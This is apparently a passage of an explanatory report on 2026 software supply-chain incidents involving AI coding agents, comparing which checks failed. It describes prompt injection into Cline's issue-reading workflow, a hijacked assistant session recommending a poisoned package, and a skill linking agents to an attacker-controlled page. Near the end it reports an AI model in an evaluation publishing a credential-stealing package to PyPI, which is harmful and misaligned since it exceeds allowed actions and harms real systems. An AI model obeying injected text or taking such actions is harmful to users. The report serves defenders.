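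Provenance could encourage overreliance. npm shows a checkmark beside packages that have it, and a hurried developer may assume that somebody has reviewed the code. A slopsquatter can get the same checkmark by publishing malware from their own public project. Requiring provenance from the expected project would stop an impostor, but a developer who first learns of a package from a model doesn't know which project to expect. For an unfamiliar package, the provenance record is mainly useful as a link to the source code and its history, which the developer still has to read.

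## Incident reports: which checks were present and whether they worked

For the 2026 edition of its LLM list, OWASP compared practitioners' opinions with recorded incidents. According to Invicti, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 (86 per cent) had enough detail to classify.

Misinformation had the largest gap between the two rankings, coming near the bottom in the practitioners' vote but near the top in the record. The record carried only a quarter of the weight, so it could raise such an entry only a little. If the final ranking were a weighted average of the two positions, a risk that came ninth in the vote and first in the record would average 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7. OWASP may combine the two differently, but a risk that practitioners underrate will probably stay low on the list even if it comes first in the record.

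Invicti thinks many teams still judge misinformation by how people used LLMs in the past, when a wrong answer usually stayed in a chat window. This is plausible, but the gap also depends on which incidents people report and how OWASP classified them.

### How reporting shapes the count

Vulnerability databases mainly collect flaws in named products. An employee who acts on a chatbot's wrong answer probably won't report it to them, so they may miss a lot of ordinary overreliance. But misinformation may be easier to report than data theft, because anyone who knows the subject can spot a false answer, while a theft may go unnoticed. The totals don't show which of these opposing biases is larger.

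An incident can also fit several categories. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding agent. OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, lists the incident as *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026). A reader going by that title would classify it as a supply-chain incident, but Cline's maintainers trace the exposed publishing token to a weakness that allowed prompt injection.

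Other incidents reach the databases late or never. In September 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of `dforge-mcp`, a tool server for AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that neither OSV nor GitHub's database had an advisory about it when the security company CloudSEK described the attack 11 days later. Incident totals also depend on the unit of counting, since a worm that infects 1,000 packages could count as one incident or as 1,000.

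The OWASP count is therefore better evidence that a kind of failure occurs than of how common it is. Reports on individual cases give more detail on which checks were present and whether they worked.

### LiteLLM: a compromised security scanner

LiteLLM is open-source software that gives an application a single interface to models from many providers. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) cites public statistics of 95 million downloads in a month, though automated builds can download the same package many times.

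LiteLLM's build system used Trivy to scan software for vulnerabilities, but the developers had not pinned Trivy to a reviewed version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that all the build steps shared one environment, which also held long-lived credentials for publishing on PyPI. They believe a compromised copy of Trivy read those credentials during a scan.

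On 24 March 2026, attackers bypassed LiteLLM's official release process and uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to a server with a name similar to LiteLLM's.

The attack was discovered by accident. According to Integrity360, a security company, a mistake in the second version made the malware start more and more copies of itself until it crashed a machine at another company, FutureSearch. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that the company was the first to alert PyPI, and that someone using the project owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub while hundreds of bots buried the discussion in spam. Without the mistake, the malware might have stayed on PyPI much longer.

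Accounts differ on how long the compromised LiteLLM packages were available. LiteLLM says they were available from 10:39 UTC for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, but Integrity360 says FutureSearch discovered the compromise at 11:48, almost half an hour after the quarantine would have begun. LiteLLM also advises anyone who installed the package before 16:00 to check their systems. A firm looking for affected computers should therefore cover the whole period from 10:39 to 16:00.

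Pinning Trivy to the digest of a reviewed version would probably have kept the compromised copy out. Running the scan without access to the publishing credentials would have prevented the attackers from using them to publish malicious versions. Pinning did protect users of LiteLLM's official Docker image (a bundle of the program and everything it needs), which used fixed versions. Waiting a day before installing new versions would also have protected users, since PyPI deleted the malicious ones the same day. The malicious versions' lack of provenance could not have warned anyone, because LiteLLM started moving to trusted publishing only after the attack.

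### Cline: an exposed token that still worked

In December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an automated workflow in which a model read every new issue users posted on GitHub. The model could run commands, so the maintainers were trusting text that any GitHub user could write. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the maintainers' own account, explains that they had limited the workflow's permissions so it could not change the source code. But this workflow shared stored files with the nightly release workflow, which had access to the publishing tokens, so an attacker could use the first workflow to reach the second.

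Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported this on 1 January 2026. The maintainers did not act until he made it public on 9 February. They then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing the tokens, but for npm they deleted the wrong one. They checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but the exposed token was of a kind that the page did not list.

On 17 February, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent. That version stayed up for about eight hours. Every file except the package's settings was identical to the previous release. Rizwan calls the addition benign and says it posed no security risk, which is too generous. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but users received an agent they had not asked for, and the same person could have used the token to publish malware.

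Rizwan does not say who noticed the unauthorised release. The maintainers could have prevented it by acting on Khan's report, which came 47 days earlier, or by trying the old token after supposedly deleting it. Cline now requires a test of this kind. A malware scan might well have passed the new version, because its only added instruction installed a program that many people install on purpose.

Cline started including provenance with the next version, so its absence from the unauthorised version was no warning either. In their own audit, the maintainers also compared every npm release from the exposed period with the source code and found no other tampering.

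### PromptMink: a malicious package in a model's commit

The security company ReversingLabs spent seven months tracking PromptMink, a campaign against cryptocurrency developers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets*, one of the campaign's packages was presented as a data validation tool but stole secrets that gave the attackers access to wallets. In February 2026, the package was added to an autonomous trading agent's code in a commit that reportedly listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author.

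The developer trusted the package and may also have trusted the model to choose it. The co-author label shows that the model helped with the commit, but not whether it suggested the package or the developer asked for it. The case therefore doesn't prove that the model recommended malware and the developer failed to check it.

Infosecurity Magazine mentions no review of the package before the commit, and a quick review might have missed the malware. The attackers published useful-looking packages to attract developers and hid the malware in other packages that these depended on. They could then replace the malicious packages while the visible ones kept their reputation. ReversingLabs counted more than 60 packages and 300 versions.

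An allow-list that covered indirect dependencies could have blocked the malware, and keeping wallet keys out of the agent's reach would have limited the theft. A waiting period is less reliable against a campaign that lasts for months. ReversingLabs attributes the campaign to a North Korean group and claims that attackers increasingly design packages to appeal to AI coding assistants. The company sells products that detect such packages, and the article cites no independent confirmation of either claim.

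The model's role is clearer in an intrusion described in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026), which attributes the account to a September report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. An attacker took over a developer's active session with a coding assistant, and the assistant then recommended a poisoned package. Once installed, the malware stole access tokens and source code. The attacker then released a worm that spread through about 100 of the company's internal code repositories. Asking the assistant whether the package was safe would have been useless, because the attacker already controlled the session.

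### The skill whose linked page changed after review

In June 2026, two researchers at the security company AIR showed that a skill can pass review and later become dangerous without any change to its files. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructs the experiment from AIR's report and public GitHub records. The skill helped users design a web page with a real Google tool. It told the agent to follow the tool's online documentation when installing what it needed, but the address it gave belonged to AIR.

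An agent with this skill trusted whatever appeared at that address. The skill went through a review before entering a popular collection and, according to Hoppe, passed every check. He points out that an honest author could have written the same instructions for a new tool that changes often. Only the address was wrong, and AIR changed the content there after the skill had spread.

The experiment became public because AIR announced it. Three months later, Hoppe found the skill's file still available on GitHub. In a later post, *Plugin4Shell*, AIR claims that it gained control of more than 26,000 agents this way. The count is the company's own and lacks independent confirmation, and AIR sells protection against such attacks.

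Checking the skill against a saved digest would not have helped, because the file stayed the same. A reviewer could have compared the address with the one on Google's website, and a firm could have limited the agent to approved servers. Requiring a person to approve every installation would have been a weaker check, because the installation would have looked like the normal setup of a Google tool.

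### Plugin4Shell: pinned versions that nobody verified

Plugin4Shell is AIR's name for a flaw in four coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. It affected even users who had reviewed a plugin and pinned it to the commit they had approved.

The agents requested that commit but never confirmed that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code while the pin still looked intact. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), Claude Code and Codex also updated plugins in the background by default, so the malicious code could reach people who had installed the plugin earlier and done nothing since.

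AIR found the flaw in May 2026, built working attacks against all four agents and told their makers in June. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed it. Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had released no fix for Copilot when AIR published its findings in September. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub replied that its own platform blocks the misleading names the attack depends on. AIR objects that Copilot also accepts plugins stored elsewhere. If both are right, Copilot users who take plugins only from GitHub are much safer than those who also take them from other places.

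The two fixes support AIR's account of the flaw, but not its claim that "millions of agents" were affected. That claim describes how many people may have been exposed, not how many were attacked, and AIR's working attacks are not evidence that criminals used the flaw. AIR also calls the whole chain "proven end to end", citing separate research in which it found 925 hijacked skills in use. But it demonstrated the takeovers and the pinning flaw separately, which is weaker evidence than a real attack that combined them.

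The agent would have prevented the attack if it had compared the downloaded plugin's commit with the approved one and refused to run the code when they differed. The agent's maker has to add this check, because the mistake happens on the user's computer after the marketplace's role has ended.

### The npm flaw: trust in an abandoned name

In Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026), researchers at Bloom Security describe how npm's trusted publishing identified the approved GitHub repository by its name alone. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could often register the old name and publish new versions of the package without stealing credentials.

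GitHub gives each repository and owner a permanent number and includes both in the identity token it sends. npm could have prevented this by checking those numbers, but it did not. GitHub permanently reserves some abandoned names, mainly those of heavily used repositories. Bloom says it excluded these and still found more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together have over a million downloads a month.

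Bloom tested the attack on a package and repositories of its own. The resulting release carried valid provenance that named the attacker's repository, which used the name the maintainer had given up. A user who remembered that name from earlier releases would have had no reason to be suspicious. Comparing the permanent number would have exposed the change.

The researchers reported the flaw on 6 June 2026, and GitHub, which owns npm, confirmed it three days later. Bloom says its last six messages went unanswered. On 2 October GitHub announced a fix that makes unused publishing arrangements expire after 48 hours, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). The first successful release now ties an arrangement to the repository's permanent identity. In its statement, GitHub did not say whether this also protects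 arrangements that maintainers used before the change. Nobody knows whether attackers exploited the flaw.

Bloom argues that AI agents make such flaws more dangerous because they install so many packages without review. It estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and almost 350 on a developer's. No outside party has confirmed these figures. The developer estimate is also hard to reconcile with *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026), which reports two to three direct installations a day on developer machines. That rate gives only 60 to 90 a month, unless it applies to each of the five or more agents that such a machine may run.

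If the figure of 350 packages per developer per month is right, checking them manually at $5 each would cost $1,750. Few firms would pay that, so most of the checking would have to be automatic. Bloom also reports that it stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. This shows that agents use such packages, but not that this one was malicious.

### Malicious releases with valid provenance

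Criminals have also produced valid provenance without exploiting this flaw, by taking over accounts that were allowed to publish. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* reports that on 1 June 2026 an attacker took 72 seconds to release malicious versions of 32 npm packages under the name of Red Hat, a software company. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains that the attacker used a maintainer's account to run a false release workflow from temporary branches, which are separate copies of the code, so the main branch's protection did not apply.

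npm accepted the releases because its rule specified the name of the workflow file but not the branch. The article's author, Proulx, notes that the provenance truthfully recorded the temporary branch, but nobody checked it. A maintainer could have prevented the attack with an optional npm setting that restricts publishing to an approved environment. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* points out that many people leave it blank, and that it works only if they also set up the matching restriction on GitHub.

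The attacker who targeted `dforge-mcp`, the tool server missing from the vulnerability databases, could change the main branch itself, so comparing branches would not have exposed the attack. They altered the release workflow to publish without anyone's approval, and the malicious version was the newest one on npm for almost 36 minutes. That version would have passed npm's signature check. CloudSEK recommends an alert whenever someone changes the events that start a release workflow, which would have given the maintainer 14 minutes' warning. CloudSEK found no evidence that the release had compromised any organisation.

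The largest of these attacks began on 4 August 2026 with keyv, a JavaScript library with about 127 million downloads a week. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, a commentary, describes an attacker who took over the GitHub account behind the project, added malicious code to the main branch and released it with valid provenance. The malware stole publishing tokens from the computers that installed it and used them to infect more than 1,280 other packages within hours. The attacker used the project's real repository and workflow, so comparing the release's provenance with that of earlier releases would probably have found nothing unusual.

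None of these incidents is known to have been discovered because provenance was missing. The nearest example is the attack on axios, but Santos-Grueiro noticed the missing provenance only in a later reconstruction.

### Three ways a check failed

The cases differ in whether anyone made the relevant check, whether it was carried through, and whether the harmful component passed it.

| Case | Check that mattered most | What went wrong |
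|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Pinning the scanner to a reviewed version | Absent |
| PromptMink | Review of a new package and its dependencies | Apparently absent |
| Cline | Removal of an exposed token | Not enforced: the old token still worked |
| Plugin4Shell | Pinning a plugin to a reviewed commit | Not enforced: the agents did not confirm which commit they had |
| Changed skill | Review of the skill's files | Passed: the danger was on a linked page |
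| npm flaw | Match with an approved repository name | Passed: a stranger could register the name |
| Red Hat, `dforge-mcp` and keyv | Valid provenance | Passed: the attacker controlled an approved account |

Some of these labels are debatable. The npm flaw could also count as a check that npm failed to enforce, because the permanent numbers were available and npm ignored them. LiteLLM ran a security scan as a check but had no check on the scanner.

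Each of these failures calls for a different response. LiteLLM could add the missing pin. Cline and the coding agents already had a rule that appeared to work, so adding another would have done little. The existing rule needed to be tested, by trying the deleted token or by offering the agent the wrong commit to see whether it refused. Repeating a check that a bad component has already passed doesn't help. A second review of AIR's skill would probably have passed it again, but a limit on which servers the agent could contact would have blocked the attack even if no one had noticed the false address.

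Slow responses made two of the cases worse. Cline's maintainers took 39 days to act on a warning, and npm's fix arrived almost four months after Bloom's report. In the meantime, anyone else who discovered either weakness could have exploited it. A firm can ask how quickly its suppliers have dealt with earlier reports.

The evidence also varies in strength. Attackers carried out the LiteLLM, Cline and PromptMink incidents, while security companies demonstrated the changed skill, Plugin4Shell and the npm flaw. A demonstration shows that an attack can work but not how often criminals use it. The maintainers of LiteLLM and Cline published unflattering details about their own mistakes, which makes those parts of their reports more credible. Their statements that nothing else was affected deserve more caution, as do security companies' estimates of how many people were exposed.

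### What the reports leave out

Incident reports can't show how well checks work overall, because companies rarely publish the attacks their checks stopped. If a registry's scanner blocks 99 malicious packages and misses one, the public will probably read a detailed account of the one it missed. That account could be very similar if the scanner had blocked nothing.

PyPI's defences partly worked in an incident that became public when Anthropic disclosed its own failed tests. Trent recounts that Claude Mythos 5, in a cybersecurity evaluation wrongly connected to the internet, found instructions naming a Python package that did not exist. The model created the package, added code to steal credentials and published it on PyPI. PyPI's defences removed it after about an hour, which limited the harm, but 15 real systems had already run it, including a security company's scanner. If PyPI had rejected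 the upload immediately, the package itself might have attracted no attention.

Published incidents probably also overrepresent clumsy attacks, because those are easier to detect. FutureSearch noticed the LiteLLM malware because it crashed a machine, and a quieter version might never have been reported.

Remedies are also easy to overrate in hindsight. A one-day waiting period would have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM, Cline and `dforge-mcp`, but it would also have delayed every urgent security fix by a day. The case reports don't record those delays. Registries could provide some of the missing evidence by regularly publishing how many malicious uploads each check blocked, how many they removed later and how many harmless packages they held up by mistake.
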